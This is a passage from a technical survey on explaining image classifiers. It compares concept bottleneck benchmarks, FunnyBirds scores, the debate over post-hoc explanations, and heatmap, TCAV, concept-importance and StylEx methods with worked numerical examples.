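None of these improved the concepts or the rule on the odd-or-even task, even in combination. Contrastive learning stopped the model from merging different digits into one concept, but the resulting concepts were no closer to the true ones. Labelling more concepts improved every measure. Autoencoder classifiers rely on reconstruction, so its failure here matters for them. However, the experiment did not include CLAP, whose theory also requires the distribution of each concept to vary with the label.

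### Robots and Sudoku boards

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduced two synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models. In the first, a model sorts pictures of robots into two fictional types. The 7,680 robots are built from nine body parts, and a known rule connects the parts to the type. The researchers can hide a concept from the model, mislabel it or make it hard to see, and then measure the effect on accuracy.

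The experiments compared four designs. The standard CBM passes on one score per concept, CEM passes on a list of numbers for each, and ProbCBM represents each as a Gaussian variable. ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction jointly. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after a user sets every uncertain concept to its true value. An ordinary neural network reached 88%.

| Model | Concepts from the true rule | Concepts an annotator would list | Same list, labelled by CLIP | Concept-task leakage |
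|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 → 92.0 | 77.6 → 85.7 | 71.9 → 53.6 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 84.2 → 89.2 | 85.8 → 87.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 0.098 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 → 90.2 | 86.1 → 86.1 | 82.1 → 73.8 | 0.108 |
| ECBM | 87.3 → 91.0 | 74.0 → 84.3 | 83.8 → 72.9 | 0.002 |

The ranking of the designs changes from column to column. With the right concepts, the standard CBM went from nearly the worst to the best once a user corrected it. The annotator's list replaces "pointy or flat feet" with the six foot shapes seen in training, but 40% of the test robots have other shapes. With this list, corrections could not supply the missing information, and none of the four designs beat the ordinary network.

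The third set of concepts uses labels from CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well a text matches an image. Correcting these concepts made the standard CBM far less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues converted the model's own concept scores to yes-or-no answers, so that 0.7, for example, became "yes". Among the robots they intervened on, this lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while using the true answers lowered it by 14.7. The model had evidently relied on leakage, which is information about the label that the exact scores contain beyond the concepts themselves. With concepts from the true rule, converting the scores did not change accuracy, while using the true answers raised it by 25.4 points.

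A related problem is that good accuracy in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model is no evidence that its named concepts matter. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with random concept vectors.

The last column of the robot table shows how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, based on one run on the annotator's list. A second measure, what predicted concepts reveal about each other, ranks the models in the same order, from 0.041 for ProbCBM to 0.000 for ECBM. ECBM's low scores are misleading because, until a user intervenes, it predicts the label directly from the image, so its concepts leak little but don't explain the prediction either.

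In the second benchmark, a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if every row, column and block is valid. The model may leave uncertain boards to a person, but it must be right on 99% of those it decides. The standard CBM decided 80% of the boards and the ordinary network only 3%, probably because the CBM learned the 27 concepts separately. ProbCBM also decided about 80%, CEM 73% and ECBM 53%, with large differences between runs. The CBM predicted concepts with 97.5% accuracy, but it still got at least one wrong on a quarter of the boards. On blurrier images, concept accuracy fell to 92.3% and the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose to 59%.

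Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks for diagnosing failures, not for ranking models, and warn that the accuracies may be higher than on real data.

### Both approaches on the same birds

None of the experiments so far compares explanations from inherently interpretable models with post-hoc explanations. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the ordinary network's accuracy but did not explain its predictions. CLAP and the methods of Leemann and colleagues both ran on Shapes3D, but with different labels and correlations, and CLAP has no score to compare.

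*FunnyBirds* (2023) evaluates both inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation methods. Its images show cartoon-like birds with five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), the dataset has 50 classes, built from 26 versions of these parts, and 50,000 training images. The program that draws the birds can redraw one without a given part, which avoids the unnatural holes left by deleting pixels from a photograph. The benchmark covers 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, as *Tell me why* (2025) notes, but only one prototype network, ProtoPNet.

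To compare such different explanations, the benchmark converts each into importance scores for the individual parts, for example by adding up the heatmap values within the wings. *ConEx* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test heatmaps, describes the benchmark's three main measures. Completeness is whether the explanation includes all the parts that matter. Contrastivity is whether the explanation changes appropriately with the class being explained. To measure correctness, researchers remove one part at a time and compare the fall in the class score with the importance the explanation gave that part.

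Both approaches often matched image regions that did not show the same bird part. Of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet matched with its prototypes, only 510 touched the same part as the prototype, and 26.3% touched no part at all. A post-hoc method swapped regions between two images to change the prediction. For pairs of birds that differed in only one part, it made an average of 1.65 swaps between regions that did not show the same part. These figures measure different things, so they do not show which approach is better.

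The main scores also depend on how the explanation is drawn. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) points out that the benchmark drew ProtoPNet's explanations as rectangular boxes and all others as detailed maps. Using similarity maps for ProtoPNet changed its scores considerably, which casts doubt on the original comparison.

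More recent results show large differences between inherently interpretable models. *SIC* (2025) compares four of them, all built on the same type of network. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, B-cos uses layers whose combined effect on an image can be shown as a heatmap, and SIC compares images with learned examples of each class.

| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
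| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| SIC | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

ProtoPNet's low correctness shows that a model can compute its predictions from prototypes and still explain poorly which parts matter. The benchmark is less suited to CLAP, and apparently no one has tested CLAP on it. A CLAP concept such as "size" would change every part of the bird, so a score for each part could not show whether the model had recovered the concept.

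## Tests of heatmaps and concept vectors on trained classifiers

A heatmap or concept vector for a trained classifier is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features the classifier uses. Researchers test these explanations indirectly, for example by randomizing the network's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes. Critics argue that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, even when post-hoc explanations have been well tested.

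### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of a model too complicated to understand must therefore differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

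An explanation can also predict a model's output well while relying on features the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a score based only on those two could produce the same pattern.

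The main complaint about heatmaps for images is that they leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Papers often print only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see the similarity.

Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, some of them are probably simple. That is a reason to look for simple models, but it doesn't prove that they exist. The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. For images, Rudin points to early prototype networks that roughly matched the accuracy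 of the networks they were built from. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well or, as a weaker measure, requiring organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The argument about perfect explanations applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, not to true statements about part of its behaviour. A statement such as "covering the wings lowers the class score by 2" can be exactly right for a network with millions of weights, but the danger is that users will infer more from it.

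Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the gap between explanation and model that Rudin describes. Using tabular data, they turned each feature's SHAP values into a curve and added the curves to get a new predictor. The closer its outputs were to the model's on unseen data, the higher the explanation scored. They scored other methods the same way, and the ranking depended on the data. SHAP scored highest on real datasets, where the features depended on each other. When the features were independent, it scored slightly below partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction for each value of a feature.

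### Replies to the argument

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that scientists often want to learn about the world, not about the model, and that an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis to test. Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Heatmaps and similar methods drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. The researchers then measured the distances between islets and fat cells directly. After controlling for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. This finding would hold even if the heatmaps had misrepresented the network.

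Oh's reply leaves much of Rudin's argument unanswered, because a doctor deciding about a single patient cannot run a follow-up study. Oh defends post-hoc explanations only for scientific use, acknowledges that the defence relies mainly on one case, and gives no measurable standard for a good enough approximation. Oh also argues that interpretable models are simplifications, since they only approximate the world. But a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model as well as about the world.

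Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend the use of post-hoc explanations in medicine (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025). They note that human experts often cannot report how they reached a judgement, yet colleagues rely on their explanations. They also argue that a doctor gains some causal understanding of a system if an approximate explanation helps the doctor predict how the output would change if the input were different. However, they accept that explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation.

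*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who disputes a diagnosis by challenging its SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation made by another system, not the model. *No silver bullet* takes the other side, noting that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and arguing that such models need explanations too.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, address part of the dispute mathematically by asking what an explanation adds for a user who already knows the prediction and the general type of model. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the number of ways the model could label a random sample of other cases, at least for some samples. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the model could still do almost anything elsewhere.

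Gradients become informative if the model is known to be simple. Suppose the score at one point is 0.5, its slope never exceeds 3 in either direction, and the slope changes by at most 4 per unit of input. At a distance of 0.1, the score could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If an explanation gives the slope at the original point as 2, the range shrinks to between 0.68 and 0.72. So post-hoc explanations can support conclusions, but only with separate evidence that the model is smooth enough. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc methods for language models can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the conditions they need.

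### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the basic heatmap for image networks. They begin with a linear classifier, which gives class c the score

S_c(I) = w · I + b

for an image I. The size of each weight shows how strongly the score responds to that pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ it behaves approximately like a linear classifier with weights

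w = ∂S_c/∂I, calculated at I₀.

The heatmap shows the absolute value of each pixel's weight. In a colour image, each pixel has three weights, and the map uses the largest absolute value. A single backward pass through the network computes all the weights.

Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards its sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. The gradient can also be zero where the evidence is strongest. Suppose a measures the evidence from a bird's beak and b the evidence from its wings, and the bird's score is a + b but cannot exceed 1. If both are 1, a small change to either leaves the score at 1, so the map is blank.

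### Grad-CAM

Raw gradient maps also tend to be noisy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer consists of feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly each feature is present at each position. In the VGG network, for example, the grids are 14 by 14. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight for class c, which is the average gradient of the class score y^c over the map's Z positions:

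α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂Aᵏ_ij.

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k Aᵏ_ij).

Suppose a "stripes" feature has weight 0.5 for "zebra" and a "wheel" feature has weight −1. At a position where stripes has activation 3 and wheel has activation 1, the heatmap value is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. At a position where stripes has activation 1 and wheel has activation 2, the sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The heatmap shows this negative sum as zero, so the user cannot see that the second position counts against "zebra".

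Some networks average each feature map over all positions and pass the averages to a linear layer. The gradient of the class score is then the same at every position in a feature map, so averaging it loses no information. The heatmap's values, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to the class score apart from a constant. The heatmap therefore correctly describes the last step of such a network, however complicated the earlier layers are.

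In other networks, averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM ignore a feature that the score depends on. For example, if the score is the activation on the left of a feature map minus the activation on the right, the gradients are 1 and −1. They average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map no weight.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest bright region. In the ImageNet localisation task, a method succeeds if the network predicts the right class and the box matches the object. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how often the box was right when the predicted class was also right. CAM is an earlier method that requires a modified network.

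| Method | Wrong class | Wrong class or box | Right box, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 30.4% | 61.1% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.4% | 56.5% | 62% |
| CAM | 33.4% | 57.2% | 64% |

This test rewards finding the object, not the evidence, so a map that correctly highlighted the background would fail.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps without needing to know what evidence the network uses. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, replacing the trained weights with random ones should change it. The researchers randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output and working back, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

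Another test used a second network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A heatmap that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

The methods included guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps are sharp and attractive, but Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical.

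| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Map changes, but still highlights the digit |

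Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the image, or by its difference from a baseline, so the shape of a bird stays visible even when the gradients are random.

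Whether a method passes depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when computed with signed values, but stayed high with absolute values. Grad-CAM passed overall, but its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, as measured by structural similarity.

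### What later work found about the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the images. In an ordinary photograph with one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so similar maps are weak evidence against the explanation method. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.

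*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the network's weights are randomized. It suggested that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could therefore change because of added noise, whether or not the original map was informative.

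*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps can score very well on these checks. A map of random noise, for example, scores well because it is completely different each time. The paper also explained why good maps may change only partly when the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and features with large activations there are still likely to have a large effect on the output, so the maps should remain somewhat similar.

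The test is therefore useful mainly for rejecting methods. A map that stays the same whatever the network has learned is unsuitable for finding faults in that network. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, but papers still draw stronger conclusions. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own model and took the low similarity between maps to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

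Results also vary between applications. Nguyen and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM and other common methods often failed tests of reproducibility and of sensitivity to the model's weights, although Grad-CAM had passed in 2018.

### Scoring heatmaps by removing pixels

A more direct test removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and measures the fall in the class score. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common version, which averages the fall over L steps:

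AOPC = (1/L) Σ_k [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. If the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the AOPC is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.63. A worse map might lower the score only to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5, for an AOPC of 0.18. The weakness is that the score may fall only because an image with missing pixels looks strange, a problem that FunnyBirds avoids by redrawing the bird.

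Other measures use only the heatmap. One is entropy, which is low when a heatmap concentrates on a few places. These can be the wrong places, though many researchers treat low entropy as a sign of quality. Selbæk and Hammer tested six measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations and checking whether each measure detected the damage. Entropy and a related measure of sparseness gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones. Infidelity, which compares an explanation with the model's response to altered inputs, failed to detect an explanation whose values had been shuffled. The experiments used tabular data, but much of the literature on these measures began with image heatmaps.

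The two-object images are better evidence than any of these scores because the researchers know which object determines the label, but they are an easy test. A method that highlights the digit rather than the shape next to it may still be unable to separate a bird's beak from its eye, and its heatmaps cannot show whether the network used the beak's colour or its length.

### How concept vectors work

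Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018) to answer questions such as whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The user chooses a layer of the network and supplies images with stripes and random images that mostly lack them. A linear classifier then separates the two groups by their activations a at that layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped images.

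The rest of the network computes the zebra score h(a) from the activations. For each zebra image, TCAV calculates how the score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. It is a global measure because it describes a whole class of images, but Wan and colleagues would call it semi-local because it is specific to one class.

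Suppose the layer has only two activations. The striped images average (4, 3) and the random ones (1, −1). If both groups are equally spread in every direction, the concept vector points along the difference, (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Let the zebra score be

h = 6a₁ − a₁² + a₂,

so that its gradient is (6 − 2a₁, 1). Four zebra images give these results:

| Image | Activations | Gradient | S |
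|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| B | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| C | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| D | (5, 2) | (−4, 1) | −1.6 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score does not reflect the size of the values, so image A counts no more than image C, although stripes affect A four times as much.

TCAV is a poor way to rank concepts because its score measures how often a concept raises the class output, not by how much. If the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear classifier head, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A concept with a tiny positive effect then gets the same score of 1 as the concept that decides almost every prediction.

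#### When the vector contains something else

The concept vector can also mix the concept with whatever else the example images have in common. Suppose that in the example a₁ measures stripes and a₂ measures grass, and that the striped images contain more grass. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then points more towards grass than towards stripes. A network that used only grass would have a gradient of (0, 1), so S would be 0.8 for every zebra and TCAV would give "stripes" the maximum score of 1. If the vector were (1, 0), which represents stripes alone, S would be 0 for every zebra.

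Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the procedure with many different sets of random images. They then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept has no consistent effect. This removes many accidental results, but it would not remove the effect of the grass, because the striped images contain it in every repetition. Repeating the procedure more times also makes the test easier to pass, because with enough repetitions even an average of 0.51 differs significantly from 0.5.

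Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could estimate how much each network relied on captions or pictures. They trained networks on photographs with captions such as "cab" printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong, so that some networks learned to rely on the caption and others on the picture. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it depended on them. The TCAV scores for the caption and picture concepts agreed closely with this measure. But a caption is much easier to separate from its surroundings than stripes or heart size, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well TCAV works for concepts that usually occur together.

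### How much a set of concepts explains

A user who tests stripes, hooves and grass may still have missed the feature that matters most. Yeh, Kim and colleagues address this in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They replace an image's activations with its concept scores, train a function to translate the scores back into activations, and let the rest of the network make its prediction. The completeness of a set of concepts C is

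η(C) = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing 50% and the concepts 80%, completeness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The method divides the total among the concepts using Shapley values, with concepts in place of pixels. Suppose wings alone have a completeness of 0.5, heads alone 0.4 and both together 0.75. Wings add 0.5 if counted first and 0.35 if counted after heads, so their share is the average, 0.425. The share for heads is 0.325, and the two shares add up to 0.75. Unlike a TCAV score, a share reflects how much information the concept contributes.

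Shapley values guarantee that the shares add up to the total, that interchangeable concepts get equal shares, and that a concept which never adds accuracy gets zero, but they don't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. If heart size h and lung shape l give complete scores, so do h + l and h − l, because the trained translation can undo the mixing. Yeh and colleagues recognise that completeness is not enough. Their method learns its own concept vectors, with a penalty that encourages each vector to match a group of similar image patches and to differ from the other vectors. The penalty makes the concepts easier to name, but there is no proof that they are the true factors.

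High completeness also doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts. The translation is trained, so it can use any correlation between the concepts and the label. If grass and stripes always occur together, the stripes concept could be fully complete for a network that relies only on grass.

### Testing importance by betting

Teneggi and Sulam address the problem of correlated concepts in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* (2024). They define importance as statistical dependence, which they test in three forms:

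- A concept is globally important if its score and the classifier's output are dependent across the population of images.
- It is globally important given the other concepts if the dependence remains once the scores of those concepts are known.
- It is locally important if adding it to some of the other concepts seen in one image changes the distribution of the output.

For the network that uses only grass, stripes would be important in the first sense but not the second, provided that grass is on the list of concepts and stripes and grass do not always occur together.

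The test works like a series of bets by a gambler who starts with one coin. In the simplest version, the gambler sees two images at a time, each with an output and a concept score, and bets that these real pairs will look different from the pairs made by swapping the two concept scores. If output and concept are independent, real and swapped pairs have the same distribution, so no strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 coins is then at most 5%, so a tester who declares a concept important once the gambler has 20 coins will make a false claim at most 5% of the time.

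The gambler's wealth after each round is

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + b_t g_t),

where b_t is the fraction staked and g_t the payoff per coin, which averages zero if the concept is irrelevant. If a strong dependence let the wealth grow by 20% a round, it would pass 20 coins after 17 rounds. A weaker dependence would take longer, so the number of rounds also provides a ranking. The tester can stop at any time without weakening the 5% limit, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test would produce more false claims.

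The 5% limit on false claims of importance applies to each concept separately, so someone who tests 20 irrelevant concepts should expect up to one false claim unless they correct for the number of tests. The versions that account for other concepts also require the joint distribution of the concepts. In practice, researchers have to estimate this from data, and the 5% limit then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

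The guarantee is much weaker when a test does not find a concept important. If the list contains both "stripes" and "striped coat", and their scores are almost identical, each adds almost nothing once the other is known. The test may then find neither important, even if the classifier depends entirely on stripes. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a concept score measures what its name suggests. Teneggi and Sulam apply the tests to models such as CLIP and use the similarity between an image and a word as the score. If the score for "stripes" also responds to grass, the test may correctly find that the score matters, but the user may wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on stripes.

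### The marks in the comparison table

The cross given to heatmaps for visually distinct features is justified. A beak's colour and length occupy the same pixels, so scoring those pixels cannot separate the two. The cross for global importance is also fair for ordinary heatmaps, because averaging them over many photographs compares positions in the frame, and a bird's head may be in the centre of one picture and the corner of the next. Adding up the values for each labelled body part would solve this, but the features would then come from the annotations.

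Taeb and colleagues' tick for predefined concepts under global importance needs qualification. TCAV measures how often a concept would raise the score, not how much the concept matters, and it can credit one concept with the effect of another. Yeh and colleagues' shares measure the size of a concept's contribution, but not whether the classifier uses the concept. The betting tests control false claims about dependence. Taeb and colleagues also list Yeh and colleagues' method under predefined concepts, although it learns its concepts from the data. The cross for learning distinct features therefore fits TCAV better than it fits that method, which at least penalises similar concepts.

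The cross for guarantees is correct under the table's definition, because neither the Shapley properties nor the 5% limit shows that a concept vector matches a true factor. But both apply to already trained classifiers and require no assumptions about how the images arose. CLAP's theorem requires strong assumptions of that kind, and its claim about concepts can be false even when those assumptions hold.

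## Tests of StyleGAN explanations on trained classifiers

TCAV can only test concepts that the user supplies. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which searches for the properties a classifier responds to and shows each one by changing it in a picture. For a classifier of cats and dogs, StylEx might enlarge a cat's pupils and measure how much the probability of "dog" rises. StylEx trains a StyleGAN image generator using the already trained classifier, then searches the generator's controls for those that change the classifier's output.

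### Style coordinates

StyleGAN2, the version StylEx builds on, turns random numbers into a list w, typically of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator then converts w into style coordinates, one for each feature map. A style coordinate scales its feature map up or down, which makes one feature of the image stronger or weaker.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) report that a generator of 1024 × 1024 pixel images has 9,088 style coordinates, and that these separate visible properties better than the earlier stages do. On faces, the DCI disentanglement score was 0.75 for the style coordinates, 0.54 for w and 0.31 for the random numbers. For example, separate coordinates control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring.

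Nobody knows the true factors of a face photograph, so Wu and colleagues calculated the score from 31 attributes labelled by pretrained classifiers, using only the clearest examples of each. The score therefore does not measure properties outside that list. It also describes only a tendency among trained generators, which a new generator may not share.

### Training the generator with the classifier

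An ordinary StyleGAN invents images from random numbers, so it cannot explain the prediction for a given photograph. StylEx adds an encoder E that turns a photograph x into w. It then appends the classifier's output C(x), and the generator G produces a reconstruction

x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).

A discriminator D learns to tell the generated images from real ones. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together, while the classifier stays fixed. The training loss is

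L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

- L_adv is low when the discriminator mistakes the generated image for a real one.
- L_reg comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in w to change the image by similar amounts.
- L_rec = |x′ − x| + LPIPS(x′, x) + |E(x′) − E(x)| compares the reconstruction with the original in three ways: by their pixels, by the features that a pretrained network computes from them (LPIPS), and by the encoder's output.
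- L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)) compares the classifier's outputs for the two images.

Without the classifier, the generator could leave out the details that matter most. A spot of disease may cover 1% of a leaf, so omitting it hardly affects the pixel comparison, and a picture of a healthy leaf can still pass the discriminator. The classifier term, L_cls, penalises the omission. If the probability of "sick" is 90% for the photograph and 50% for the reconstruction, L_cls is 0.51, but if the reconstruction gets 85%, it is only 0.01. When Lang and colleagues trained a generator on retinal photographs without the classifier, all its images fell into the "healthy" class.

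However, the classifier term compares only outputs, not the reasons for them. Suppose a classifier detects an eye disease from either bleeding or yellow deposits. Because the appended score indicates illness, the generator could draw deposits for a patient who has only bleeding and still match the classifier's output. The pixel comparison discourages this, but only weakly if the lesions are small.

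### The AttFind search

After training, the AttFind procedure searches for the style coordinates that most affect the classifier. It starts from images that the classifier does not assign to a chosen class. For each image, it raises or lowers one coordinate, generates the altered image, and records the change in the class's logit (the score before conversion to a probability).

The table gives made-up numbers for how much the "dog" logit changes when AttFind alters four pictures of cats. Each row uses the direction that raises this logit more on average.

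| Coordinate | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pupils | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Drooping ears | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Open mouth | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

AttFind selects larger pupils first because they have the highest average effect. It then removes every image on which that change had a large effect, for example above 2, which leaves cats 3 and 4. On these two images, the average effect is 0.1 for drooping ears and 2.0 for an open mouth, so AttFind selects the mouth second and removes cat 4. The ears come last, with an effect of 0.2 on cat 3. The search stops when it has found the requested number of coordinates or has no images left. AttFind also discards any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions, because its effect on the classifier has no consistent direction.

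Removing images makes the list more varied. Drooping ears would add little for a user who already knows about the pupils, because both affect the same cats. But the list is then no longer ordered by average effect, since the ears have a higher overall average than the mouth.

StylEx can explain a single prediction by listing the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output for that image, or by making one change after another, choosing the most effective at each step, until the prediction flips.

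### How often ten changes flip the prediction

Lang and colleagues tested whether altering the coordinates they found was enough to change a classifier's decisions. They altered up to ten coordinates for each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted the predictions that flipped. All six classifiers were at least 95% accurate.

The first two columns of results use an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier, and differ only in how the researchers selected the coordinates. The method of Wu and colleagues chooses the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes, without measuring their effect on the classifier. The last column shows results for the full StylEx method.

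| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from AttFind, and training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. On retinas, AttFind achieves nothing without that training, because the ordinary generator produces only healthy eyes. On leaves, both improve the results. The comparison with Wu and colleagues is not entirely fair, since they designed their method to edit images, not to explain classifiers, but Lang and colleagues knew of no direct competitor.

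A plausible reason for the low result for cats and dogs is that the animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are too few. With 40 changes, StylEx flipped 94% of the predictions. But someone who wants to know why the classifier answered "cat" would then have up to 40 properties to consider, so an explanation can have a high flipping rate without being simple.

### What a flip does and does not show

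When the researchers changed an image and the classifier's output flipped, that was direct evidence that the change affected the classifier. A correlation between glasses and the label "old" could arise even if the classifier ignored glasses.

A StyleGAN explanation shows what a classifier responds to, but it is not evidence about the world. For example, adding glasses to a portrait shifts the age classifier's output toward older, and Lang and colleagues stress that this shift may reflect a bias in the training data. Similarly, a doctor who sees that a certain change to a retinal image raises the score for disease needs other evidence to decide whether that change is a sign of the disease.

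A flipped prediction also does not prove that the visible change caused it. A coordinate that enlarges the pupils may also imperceptibly alter the texture of the fur, and classifiers can react strongly to such faint patterns. *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a replication that retrained StylEx on three datasets at low resolution, found that the generated images became less realistic as the number of changed attributes grew. Some flips may therefore happen because the image looks unrealistic, which is also a problem for tests that delete pixels. The replication still supported the claim that the attributes are sufficient to flip predictions.

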